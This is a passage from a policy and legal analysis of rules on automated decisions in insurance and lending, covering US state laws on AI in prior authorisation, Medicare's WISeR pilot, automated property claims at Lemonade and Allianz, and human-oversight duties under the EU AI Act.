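Its next clauses require the tool to base its determination, as applicable, on the patient's medical history, the circumstances described by the treating doctor, and other relevant information in the clinical record. The tool may not rely *solely* on data about a group. This restriction is more relevant to a program such as nH Predict, which compares a patient with millions of others, than to PxDx. PxDx would fail the requirement to use the patient's medical history, because it read only the codes on the claim.

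The central clause forbids the software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on the basis of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the clinical issues must make the determination by reviewing and considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. PxDx would clearly fail this test too, because a signature alone does not meet the requirement to review and consider this information.

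The more natural reading of the rules leaves insurers free to approve automatically. The software ban covers only denying, delaying and modifying, and the older rule restricts only who may deny or modify. Read literally, though, the requirement that a clinician make each "determination of medical necessity" could cover approvals too.

Other clauses prohibit unlawful discrimination, require fair and consistent use of the tool, and bar it from replacing a health provider's decisions or harming the patient directly or indirectly. The ban on harm is hard to apply because nearly any tool used on millions of claims will contribute to some bad outcome, and the law sets no acceptable rate of harm. The plan must also review the tool's performance periodically, restrict its use of patients' data, describe the tool in its written policies, and let the regulator inspect it, but it doesn't have to tell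 each patient that software flagged her claim.

The Department of Managed Health Care enforces these rules against health plans, and the Department of Insurance enforces them against insurers. Patients may also be able to enforce them by suing, since the judge in *Kisting-Leung* allowed a patient to sue under the unfair competition law over a breach of the older clinician rule.

### How other states' laws compare

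Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws of this kind in 2025. In July 2026, the law firm Sheppard Mullin counted four more states with new laws or comprehensive restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). Iowa has permitted AI in prior authorisation since 1 July 2026. Georgia's SB 444, which takes effect in January 2027, lets insurers use AI to automate tasks and as part of making decisions, but requires a human reviewer to conduct a review involving a clinical peer before any denial.

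| Law | Condition for a medical denial | Disclosure and inspection | Would PxDx fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgment | No special rule for AI | Yes, because doctors signed in batches |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care, and must use the patient's own clinical information | Insurers report whether they used AI in denials, and regulators may inspect the tools | Yes, because the software read only codes |
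| Nebraska LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | Insurers tell the regulator, doctors, patients and the public that they use AI | Uncertain |
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | The insurance commissioner may inspect the system | Yes, because the software selected the claims for denial |
| Georgia SB 444 | A human reviewer conducts a review involving a clinical peer, whose judgment AI may not supersede | No duty to tell patients or doctors | Probably, if PxDx counts as AI |

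Each state's insurance regulator enforces that state's law. None of the conditions in the table prevents an insurer from approving a claim automatically. Only Maryland and California list in their AI provisions the kinds of patient information that the tool must use.

Nebraska's wording leaves Cigna the most room to defend PxDx. The company could argue that a fixed list of codes isn't AI, or that the list wasn't the *sole* basis for a denial because a doctor approved the denial. The patients would answer that the list was still the sole basis if the doctor added nothing. A court would then have to decide whether pressing a button is a medical decision, which the California judge also considered.

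The Texas law has the opposite problem. If "partly" covers a recommendation that a doctor reads and follows, an insurer could break the law even if the doctor studies the whole file. The law exempts administrative support and fraud detection, so an insurer might be allowed to use software to collect records but not to suggest a decision. That would reduce automation bias, but it would also rule out a tool that correctly warns a doctor about a dangerous combination of treatments.

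Arizona's approach is the simplest. It bars doctors from relying solely on recommendations from any other source, whether a program or a nurse, so nobody has to decide what counts as AI. But an inspector would still need evidence of how the doctor worked, and requiring "independent medical judgment" doesn't produce that evidence by itself.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The federal government is testing a similar division of work in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required prior authorisation. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It is due to run until the end of 2031, according to the Office of Representative DelBene (2026). The model covers services including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations.

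Private contractors use AI to evaluate requests for these services. A doctor may treat a patient without requesting approval first, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. A qualified clinician must review every denial, which is much the same rule that private insurers in California must follow, but the way Medicare pays the contractors puts severe pressure on this rule.

Contractors receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews. According to DLA Piper (2026), the government's view is that this does not reward denials, because contractors have an incentive to decide correctly the first time and Medicare will cut their payments if it finds deficiencies. EFF, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. According to these records, contractors receive nothing for denials reversed on appeal, but low quality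 scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%.

A rough calculation shows how weak that penalty could be. Suppose a contractor receives 10% of the savings and each procedure costs $5,000. It earns $500,000 from 1,000 correct denials. If it also denies 1,000 necessary procedures, and appeals reverse 9.6% of those, as in the Medicare Advantage example, it earns another $452,000. A 10% penalty on the total leaves about $857,000, which is still about $357,000 more than it would have earned from the correct denials alone. Real contractors also risk losing the government's business, and patients denied costly procedures may appeal more often. The calculation illustrates an incentive and is not evidence of how any contractor has behaved.

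The early results are troubling, particularly the delays. Contractors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but EFF found that they missed this deadline for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Senator Cantwell's office cites hospital association data from 16 hospitals in Washington State, where patients waited two to four times longer for procedures in the programme. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. These accounts come from critics and people who chose to complain, but the missed deadlines also appear in the programme's own status reports.

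Two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved, and Medicare required it to submit a plan to correct its performance. A high denial rate doesn't by itself show that a contractor was wrong, because the government chose these services for their history of waste. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on these services, and predicted that the programme would have a modest effect in its first year. Denial rates for each service and the time clinicians spent on each denial would be more informative.

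Another contractor, Innovaccer, warned before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. That was the safer choice for patients, but it could help them only if the approvals reached them. In March, doctors complained of long waits in Ohio, which was Innovaccer's territory.

Congress may end the programme early. A determination by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, opened the way to repeal, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

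### Should machines only approve?

Both the state laws and WISeR are based on the principle that software may approve a request but only a clinician may deny it. An automatic approval gives a patient an answer within seconds and spares her doctor paperwork. If the approval is wrong, the insurer can find it later in an audit and correct its rules. But a patient who goes without treatment because of a wrong denial may suffer lasting harm. Most requests are approved anyway, so automating approvals also gives clinicians more time to review the disputed ones.

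Delay weakens this case. Suppose software approves 800 of 1,000 requests and refers the other 200 to clinicians. If the insurer employs too few clinicians, those 200 patients wait, and for someone in pain a long wait is much like a denial. California's law forbids software to delay care, but a staff shortage can also delay it. A rule that reserves denials to clinicians needs a deadline and an incentive to meet it. If requests were approved automatically once the deadline passed, slow reviews would cost the insurer money.

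The cost of human review is a weaker objection. If a clinician costs $150 an hour and spends five minutes on a file, the review costs $12.50. Adding a nurse, requests for records and a letter may bring the cost closer to the few hundred dollars that Cigna's former executives described. If an insurer must do a real review before denying a $350 blood test, paying the claim will often be cheaper. So for small bills, a strict human-review law works much like a rule that insurers must pay. Premiums rise a little, and patients receive some tests they didn't need.

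Rubber-stamping is more serious because it can remove the rule's benefit while leaving the rule in place. Clinicians who receive only the requests that software didn't approve may expect to deny them, and when UnitedHealthcare tested such a system, its clinicians denied more. An insurer could counter this by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved, which would also make it easier to see whether clinicians exercise judgment.

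The remaining objection is that automatic approvals lead to wrong payments. Clinics that learn which diagnosis codes guarantee payment may use them more often, and some unnecessary treatments are harmful as well as expensive. Suppose 5% of automatic approvals are wrong and a reviewer would catch half of them. Reviewing an approval would then save 2.5% of the treatment's price on average, so a $12.50 review would save money overall if the treatment costs more than $500, and a $200 review would do so if it costs more than $8,000.

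This suggests that insurers should approve cheap, low-risk tests automatically, such as laboratory tests, and have a person check expensive or dangerous treatments, such as spinal implants, before approving or denying them. For the cheap tests, insurers can check a random sample after payment and stop approving a test automatically if they find too many errors or signs of fraud.

### Employer plans beyond the reach of state law

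These state laws do little for many Americans with private insurance because of how their employers pay for health care. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except laws that regulate insurance. In *Kisting-Leung*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied this exception to the state's older clinician rule. The judge reasoned that the rule changes the bargain between insurers and members because Californians can no longer accept denials without a clinician's review in return for a lower premium.

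But ERISA also bars states from treating an employer's plan as an insurance company. Under a self-funded plan, the employer pays its workers' medical bills from its own money and hires a company such as Cigna to process the claims. A state insurance law can bind the policies that Cigna sells but generally can't bind self-funded plans, which cover most workers with employer coverage. Few people would know which kind of plan they have. Two people with the same insurer's name on their cards may have the same test denied by the same process, yet only the one whose plan isn't self-funded can rely on state law.

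The fiduciary claim in *Kisting-Leung* could matter more to such workers, because it rests on ERISA and on the plan's promise that a medical director will decide. An employer could weaken that protection by changing the plan's wording. Federal rules require a plan to consult a health professional when a member appeals a denial based on medical judgment, and most plans must offer an outside review after that. The rules don't require a clinician to read the file before the first denial.

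Traditional Medicare is a federal programme, so state insurance laws don't govern WISeR either. Arizona and Texas are both in the pilot and have laws on human review, but their older residents depend on the federal government's clinician requirement for its contractors.

### Federal efforts to limit state AI laws

State laws also face federal pressure. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Congress was still considering AI legislation in May 2026, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and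 Claims Review* (2026).

Congress could override the state health insurance laws. But under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute normally displaces a state law that regulates insurance only if the statute specifically relates to insurance. A broad ban on state AI rules might therefore leave the courts to decide whether California's SB 1120 is an AI law or an insurance law. Arizona's rule and California's older one are in a stronger position because they regulate who may deny a medical claim and don't mention AI.

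## Small property claims: automatic payment and human denial

Lawmakers who reserve medical denials for clinicians assume that these decisions need professional judgment, but a claim for a fridge full of food spoiled by a power cut rarely needs it. The loss is a few hundred dollars, other records can usually confirm the power cut, and an insurer that pays too little can send the rest later. Insurers have automated many property claims of this kind, but they involve people at different points.

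### Two systems for small claims

Lemonade, a US insurer founded in 2015, takes claims through an app. The customer answers a chatbot's questions and records a short video about what happened. Software compares the claim with the policy, looks for signs of fraud, and either orders the payment or sends the claim to an employee. The company's best-known example is a December 2016 claim for a stolen winter coat. Lemonade says its software took three seconds to check the policy, run 18 anti-fraud algorithms and send payment instructions to the bank.

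When Lemonade prepared to list its shares in 2020, it told investors that its software handled about a third of claims from start to finish. It later put the share at about 55%. Both figures come from the company, which has not tied them to a published limit on claim value. The software's share of the money paid out can be much smaller than its share of claims. For example, if 55% of claims average $300 and the rest average $3,000, the software decides about 11% of what the insurer pays.

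Lemonade's statements about denials are harder to reconcile. The 2020 filing described software that could pay or decline a claim without human intervention. In May 2021, after an outcry over a tweet about spotting "non-verbal cues" of fraud in customers' videos, the company said it had never let AI reject claims automatically. Both statements could be true if "declining" meant only closing claims that fail on simple arithmetic, such as a loss smaller than the deductible, though a customer who gets nothing would still call that a rejection.

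Allianz, a German insurer, began using Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025. The system uses seven AI agents to handle claims of up to A$500 for food that spoiled in a power cut, which arrive in large numbers after storms. One agent plans the steps and another protects data. Three others check whether the policy covers the loss, compare the customer's account with the weather, and look for signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount, and an audit agent summarises the case for an employee, who decides whether to pay.

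| | Lemonade | Project Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Simple claims on several kinds of policy | Food spoiled in a power cut |
| Value limit | No general limit published | A$500 |
| Completed without a person | About 55% | None |
| Speed | Seconds for the fastest claims | Agents finish in under five minutes; total time down 80% |
| When a person decides | When the software passes a claim on | Before every payment |

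The speed figures also come from the company. If a spoiled-food claim used to take three days, an 80% cut leaves about 14 hours, and the agents use only five minutes of that. Nearly all of the 14 hours is spent waiting for the employee or the bank. Allianz could therefore speed up payment much more by letting the software approve claims than by making the agents faster.

### Why these payments suit software

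The small amount limits what a mistake can cost, but the evidence matters just as much. Weather records and the electricity company's outage reports are independent of the claim, so software can check the customer's story without judging her honesty. A claim of A$500 for a stolen necklace would be much harder to check, because a receipt proves that she bought it but not that it was stolen.

Errors in small payments are also easy to correct, unlike some other mistakes an agent could make. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, drew this distinction at an August 2026 meeting recorded in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). An employee can correct false information that a chatbot gives a customer, but an insurer may never recover if an agent deletes its claims records to free storage space. So a small payment is low-risk only if the agent making it can't do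 anything more serious.

A limit on each claim doesn't limit the total loss, however. If a weather agent places a storm in the wrong district and the software pays 10,000 invalid claims of $300, the mistake costs $3 million. Dishonest customers may also learn the limit and claim just below it. An insurer can guard against both by capping how much the software may pay in a day and by checking a random sample of payments.

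### Low offers, fraud scores and delay

A rule that software may approve claims but not deny them would permit everything described so far, but it would also allow an insurer to underpay claims.

Suppose software approves 10,000 claims for losses of $400 each but underpays each by 10%. The insurer keeps $400,000. If 1% of the customers complain and receive the missing $40, it pays back $4,000. Nobody has received a denial, so no reviewer has looked at any of these claims. An auditor who compared 200 of the payments with full valuations could find the problem. If the shortfalls in that sample averaged $40 with a standard deviation of $80, the 95% confidence interval would run from about $29 to $51, well above zero.

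Few customers would sue over $40, and they cannot always sue as a group. In September 2026 a federal judge declined to approve a class action accusing the car insurer GEICO of underpaying for written-off vehicles (Simpson, 2026, *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New Jersey*). In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, attorneys at Cohen Ziffer, who represent policyholders, argue that software designed to optimise payouts may support a claim of bad faith against the insurer. They advise customers in coverage lawsuits to demand the software's training data.

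Software can correct low offers too. Matt Morgan, a Texas legislator, suggested at a 2025 meeting that AI could check an adjuster's estimate for a damaged car or house and point out ten missing items. For this to work, the insurer has to set the software to look for underpayments as well as overpayments.

A fraud score can harm honest customers even when their claims aren't denied. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Investigators then receive 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged customers have done nothing wrong. Most of these honest customers will be paid, but only after more questions and paperwork. If the model flags 4% of honest claims from one group of customers and 8% from another, honest people in the second group are twice as likely to face this delay. An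 audit that compared only denial rates might find no difference between the groups.

The delay can harm a household even when the claim is small, because a family that lost a week's groceries needs the money now. Human approval can also cause delay. If a storm brings 5,000 claims and an employee spends two minutes on each, the reviews take 167 hours, or a week's work for about four people.

### *Huskey v. State Farm*

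A lawsuit against State Farm, a large US home insurer, alleges this kind of harm. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued in federal court in Chicago in December 2022 after filing a claim for hail damage. She alleges that State Farm's screening software led it to scrutinise Black customers' claims more closely than white customers', so Black customers waited longer and had more trouble getting paid.

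Huskey's evidence includes a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. Black customers were 39% more likely than white customers to report having to submit extra paperwork, and 20% more likely to report at least three conversations with the company before it approved a claim. The survey supports the allegation of unequal treatment, but it relies on people's memories and can't show whether software, an employee or the type of damage caused the difference. She could not see how State Farm had scored her claim.

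In September 2023 Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer allowed a disparate-impact claim to proceed under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers services connected with housing, and dismissed the claims under other parts of the act. Like the early ruling against Cigna, hers did not decide whether the allegations were true. The case then moved to discovery, where the plaintiffs can demand evidence about the software.

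The lawsuit relies on the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015, and not on the lending rules that the CFPB rewrote in 2026. A law requiring a human to make every denial would not have helped Huskey much with the extra scrutiny she alleges, because an insurer can impose that scrutiny on a claim it eventually pays.

### What insurance supervisors expect

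Supervisors have mostly regulated how insurers manage their software, an approach that can cover underpayment and delay as well as denial. In August 2025 the EU supervisor EIOPA published an opinion on AI governance and risk management. It covers insurance AI outside the AI Act's prohibited and high-risk categories, which includes claims handling.

Under the opinion, insurers should assess how much harm each system could do and set their controls accordingly. They should consider how many customers it affects, how sensitive the data are and how independently it acts. People should oversee the system throughout its life. The board is responsible for the insurer's use of AI, while compliance and audit staff have defined roles and employees receive training suited to their work. If a model is hard to explain, the insurer can partly compensate with closer human oversight.

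EIOPA also expects insurers to give customers adequate ways to seek redress when an AI system harms them. That could help a customer who gets a low offer, but it doesn't entitle her to have a person decide the claim in the first place. She also can't count on Article 22 of the GDPR, because the refusal of a €200 food claim may not affect her significantly enough for it to apply.

US regulators began in a similar way. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI. Under the bulletin, insurers are expected to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, and to consider the possible harm to consumers and how far people take part in the final decision. The bulletin is guidance on using AI in line with existing laws, including those on unfair and deceptive practices. It is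 not a model law or a regulation, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* explains.

By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance. California may go further. In November 2026, its insurance department asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

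The regulators developed a questionnaire, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, to check what insurers do. An insurer lists how many AI systems it uses in each area, including claims and fraud, and how many of its models directly affect consumers. For those uses, it must explain whether a person is in the loop, whether the system handles large volumes, how staff find and fix errors, and whether the company cut jobs when it introduced the system. It also describes how it assesses a system's autonomy and whether the system's actions are reversible.

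By asking these questions about Lemonade or Nemo, a regulator could find out whether the employee who approves food claims ever changes an amount, or how long flagged customers wait. But regulators don't have to use the supplement, and it creates no new duties for insurers. Insurers also set their own criteria for which models are high-risk. The answers stay confidential, so a customer can't use them to challenge a payment.

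Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, began testing the supplement in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI systems evaluation tool*. The regulators planned two rounds of public comment and a vote on adoption at their autumn meeting, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, told the August meeting that a company should be able to show evidence of a case in which a person challenged the software's result, changed it or stopped the process. When he asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop, but he hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation.

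Imsirovic reserves the strictest controls for systems that act autonomously where the outcome is important, such as an agent that routes and pays claims. Such a system needs a record of every action, clear limits, a way to undo its actions and a person with the authority to override it. He considers most AI agents in insurance to be early pilots, but the tools for building them are spreading quickly. He cites research by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, which found that the number of servers through which agents can make payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

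Some regulators want binding rules. Colorado's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, argues that if the NAIC does not write a model law, "somebody else will fill that void" (Ross, 2026, *NAIC summer 2026*). In 2026, Colorado's legislature gave the state attorney general broad authority over AI, but not over insurers' use of it, because a 2021 law had already put that under the insurance commissioner.

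### New Jersey's A5494 and similar bills

State legislators have started to address that gap by proposing rules on individual denials. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5494 would bar insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a home, car or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). On 16 November 2026, an Assembly committee advanced a bill on AI in insurance claims, apparently this one, along with bills on tenant screening and mortgage lending (Brodner, 2026, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*).

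The penalty could deter large-scale automation. An insurer whose software unlawfully denied 1,000 claims could face up to $5 million in penalties, far more than it would save on small claims. But a ban on AI making the final decision doesn't specify what the person must do. If the bill requires nothing more, an employee could sign denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, and each would count as a human decision.

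NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is much more demanding. NCOIL, the National Council of Insurance Legislators, drafts bills that states can adopt, and this one covers every kind of insurance. A person with the authority to deny the claim would have to analyse its facts and the policy terms independently of any algorithm, and review the accuracy of the software's output. The insurer would have to record the decision-maker's name, the date and time, and the basis for each denial, including anything the software contributed.

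The time record may be the draft's most useful provision. An examiner who found 50 denials signed within ten seconds could tell that nobody had analysed the facts. The draft also requires every denial letter to state that AI was not the sole basis for the decision, but a sentence that appears in every letter won't help a customer judge whether anyone read her claim.

The draft model also applies when an insurer denies any portion of a claim, so if an insurer accepted a claim for spoiled food but refused to pay for the meat, a person would have to make that decision. The draft is less clear about what happens if the software accepts every item but values them all too low. Another clause bars AI from being the sole basis for deciding whether to "adjust or deny" a claim. In insurance, adjusting can mean the whole process of assessing and settling a claim. On that reading, the clause could prohibit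 Lemonade's automatic payments as well as automatic denials.

The NCOIL draft grew out of failed Florida legislation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*. Florida legislators tried again in 2026 with *CS/CS/HB 527*, which expressly allows AI to assist with claims but requires a qualified person to make any decision to deny or reduce one. "Reduce" covers at least some low offers, though an insurer might argue that it has reduced nothing if the customer never named an amount.

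The Florida bill would also apply to workers' compensation and health maintenance organisations, according to AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026). AIF, a business lobby, opposed the bill, which received a favourable report on the House floor that day. A similar Florida Senate bill, *SB 202*, would bar AI from being the sole basis for adjusting or denying a claim. None of these proposals restricts who receives a high fraud score or limits how long that person waits.

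### The industry's objections

Insurers and technology companies set out their case in November 2025, at the meeting recorded in NCOIL's *Financial Services & Multi-Lines Issues Committee Draft Minutes* (2026). J.P. Wieske of the American InsurTech Council argued that many denials involve no judgment, such as when a customer has reached the policy's limit or submitted the same bill twice. The draft model defines "algorithm" so broadly that a person would have to analyse even these claims.

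Wieske is right about the limit, because applying it takes only subtraction. Duplicates are less certain, because two genuine food claims from the same address after two storms in a month could look like one claim submitted twice. A sensible exemption would cover denials that follow from a fixed amount or an explicit exclusion, and would let the customer reach a person quickly if the recorded facts are wrong.

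He also warned about cost. US health insurers process about three billion claims a year, and he said software settles more than 90% of claims in many cases. If 10% of the three billion were simple denials and each human check cost $10, the checks would cost $3 billion a year, but only $1 per claim when spread over all claims. An extra $1 is negligible on a home insurance claim worth thousands of dollars, but it matters more for very small claims.

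Wieske's strongest objection was that a person can close the case as the software recommends because the employer expects it. His group proposed a law requiring insurers to test and document their AI and regulators to inspect the results. He compared this to existing examinations, in which regulators check a sample of claims handled by people. Such samples could include payments and delayed claims, so they could catch harms that a rule about denials misses. But they would not ensure that a person decides a customer's claim before the insurer refuses it.

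The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies opposed any new model law for property insurers. Its representative, Matt Overturf, argued that existing law already forbids unfair treatment, whether by a person or a computer, and that legislators wrongly assume AI is riskier than human judgment. Both points are partly right, since people also make mistakes and treat similar claims differently. But an existing duty is hard to enforce if nobody knows how the insurer reached its decision. Matt Lehman, an Indiana legislator, described an insurance agent who was stopped halfway through a quote for a home, with "AI and other factors" as the only explanation.

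When asked whether people still look at every aspect of insurers' work, Overturf said he would "imagine so in some way, shape, or form". That answer is too vague to replace a legal requirement. Peter Kochenburger, who represents consumers at the NAIC, rejects the argument that it is too early to regulate. He says AI changes so quickly that opponents could make that argument indefinitely.

George Lang, an Ohio senator who expects AI to lower costs for consumers, suggested a compromise. Insurers would let the software decide, tell customers it had done so and offer them a person. This would be cheap, but if property customers behave like Medicare patients, few would ask for one. It would work better if insurers made the offer with payments as well as denials and included an itemised valuation. A customer who receives $300 for a $400 loss could then see which item the software had undervalued.

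## The EU AI Act: credit scoring inside the high-risk rules, claims handling outside

Most of the US proposals on property claims distinguish between denials made by a person and denials made by software. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead classifies software by its purpose. A system that scores loan applicants is high-risk, and so subject to the Act's strictest duties short of prohibition, whether it decides alone or only advises a loan officer. A system that handles claims for a private health insurer generally is not high-risk, even if it denies payment for an operation without human review.

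The Act divides the duties between the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) and the deployer (the company that uses it). A bank that builds its own scoring model is both. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers evaluating people's creditworthiness and establishing their credit scores, and point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The most detailed interpretation of both is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the Commission promised a final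 version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. It had apparently not adopted one by early December.

### Building a credit score that people can oversee

Suppose a software company sells a bank a system that estimates each applicant's risk of default and recommends refusing anyone whose risk is above 10%. Article 14 requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current text (European Commission, *Article 14*) lists five abilities the design must give overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

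Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults. The bank's staff would need to know, for example, that the score is less accurate for applicants with little credit history. The company could give them a monthly comparison of predicted and actual missed payments, so they notice if the model starts to understate risk.

The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is weak because awareness may not change what people do. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about discrimination did not stop a biased model from swaying professionals' choices. Hiding the recommendation until the loan officer has recorded her own view would probably do more than a warning.

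Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A loan officer who sees "12%" needs to know that it means a 12% chance of default within a year, how uncertain the estimate is and which facts raised it. Article 14 doesn't specify which interpretation tool to use, and the common methods for explaining a score can identify the wrong factors.

The officer must also be free to disregard, override or reverse the score, or not to use the system. The company must therefore give the officer a way to approve an applicant whom the model scores at 12%, and to reopen a refusal that the software has already issued.

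Finally, overseers must be able to halt the system "in a safe state". For a credit score, a safe state presumably means that staff take over new applications. Stopping the model would also harm applicants if the software then refused everyone or left them waiting for weeks.

None of this requires a person to look at every application. Article 14 requires human confirmation of each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally verify a match. For other systems, oversight must suit the risks, the context and how independently the system acts. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, advises in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) that people must be present somewhere in the process, but considers it often impossible or undesirable for them to intervene in every decision. It expects more checks and governance when people have less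 control.

A bank could therefore comply with Article 14 by having people supervise software that refuses applicants by itself. Whether a refused applicant can insist on a human review depends on other laws, mainly Article 22 of the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. If tests showed that overseers caught none, a provider would struggle to argue that people can oversee its system effectively, but it is unclear what share they would have to catch.

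### What the lender must do

An override button is of little use to an officer whose manager punishes overrides. Under Article 26(2) of the Act, the bank must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. These requirements are close to the conditions for meaningful human involvement, but they don't mention time. "Support" could include enough time, since an officer with 200 files to clear in a day can't use her authority.

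Article 26 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also requires the bank to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to create a serious risk. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

The bank must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, before first using it. Article 27 exempts most private companies from this assessment, but not those that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing. The assessment must describe how and how often the bank will use the system, which groups it could affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The bank must then send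 the results to the supervisory authority.

A careful assessment could be very useful because it would make the bank consider whether its 10% cutoff shuts out many recent immigrants with thin files, and whether officers could obtain rent records or foreign credit histories for them. But a careless bank could simply list "possible bias" as a risk and "human review" as the remedy. Article 27 requires the bank to describe its oversight but not to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes, and it sets no level of harm at which the bank must abandon the system.

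### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a refused applicant the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, in this case the bank (European Commission, *Article 86*). The bank must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It might tell her that the software estimated her risk at 12%, that an officer checked her bank statements and agreed, and that two missed payments and a short credit history counted most against her.

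The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right covers decisions in which a human played a real part.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and most borrowers will have one under the Consumer Credit Directive. It should therefore add most for borrowers outside that directive, such as mortgage applicants and self-employed people borrowing for their businesses. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the Article 86 right may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the one in the GDPR.

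Applicants may also struggle to get an explanation when a bank buys scores from a credit agency. The European Commission's draft treats an agency that runs a scoring system and shares the results with lenders as the deployer. But under Article 86, an applicant can demand an explanation only from a deployer that made the decision. The agency could say that the bank decided, and the bank that it doesn't operate the AI system. OQ faced much the same problem with SCHUFA, and a court could solve this one in the same way, by treating the score itself as the decision.

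### Which systems are inside

The Commission's draft sorts the main uses in lending and insurance as follows:

| What the system does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores people for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes | Point 5(b) lists it |
| Scores people and sets their interest rates in one integrated process | Yes | It includes credit scoring |
| Only sets interest rates, using a score from another system | No | Point 5(b) doesn't list pricing |
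| Scores companies | No | Point 5(b) covers only people |
| Values a house as security for a loan | No | It assesses the house, not the borrower |
| Monitors existing loans for signs of default, for internal purposes | No | The bank has already granted the credit |
| Decides whether to offer life or health insurance, or at what price | Yes | Point 5(c) lists it |
| Prices motor or home insurance | No | Point 5(c) covers only life and health |
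| Handles claims on private health insurance | No | Point 5(c) doesn't list claims |

Some of these distinctions are less clear than they look. A bank can't take a score out of the high-risk class by dividing the work among several programs, because the European Commission would assess the programs as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision. A pricing program that works closely with the score could therefore be high-risk too. The draft also counts an increase in a credit card limit as access to an essential service. A bank that used its monitoring software to decide who gets an increase would have trouble arguing that the software was only for internal purposes.

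The Commission also limits point 5(b) to essential services, a restriction it takes from the Act's recitals. Scoring used only for premium credit cards or holiday loans would fall outside the point. The provider has to show that its system serves no essential purpose, so a general-purpose score remains high-risk even if one lender uses it for holiday loans.

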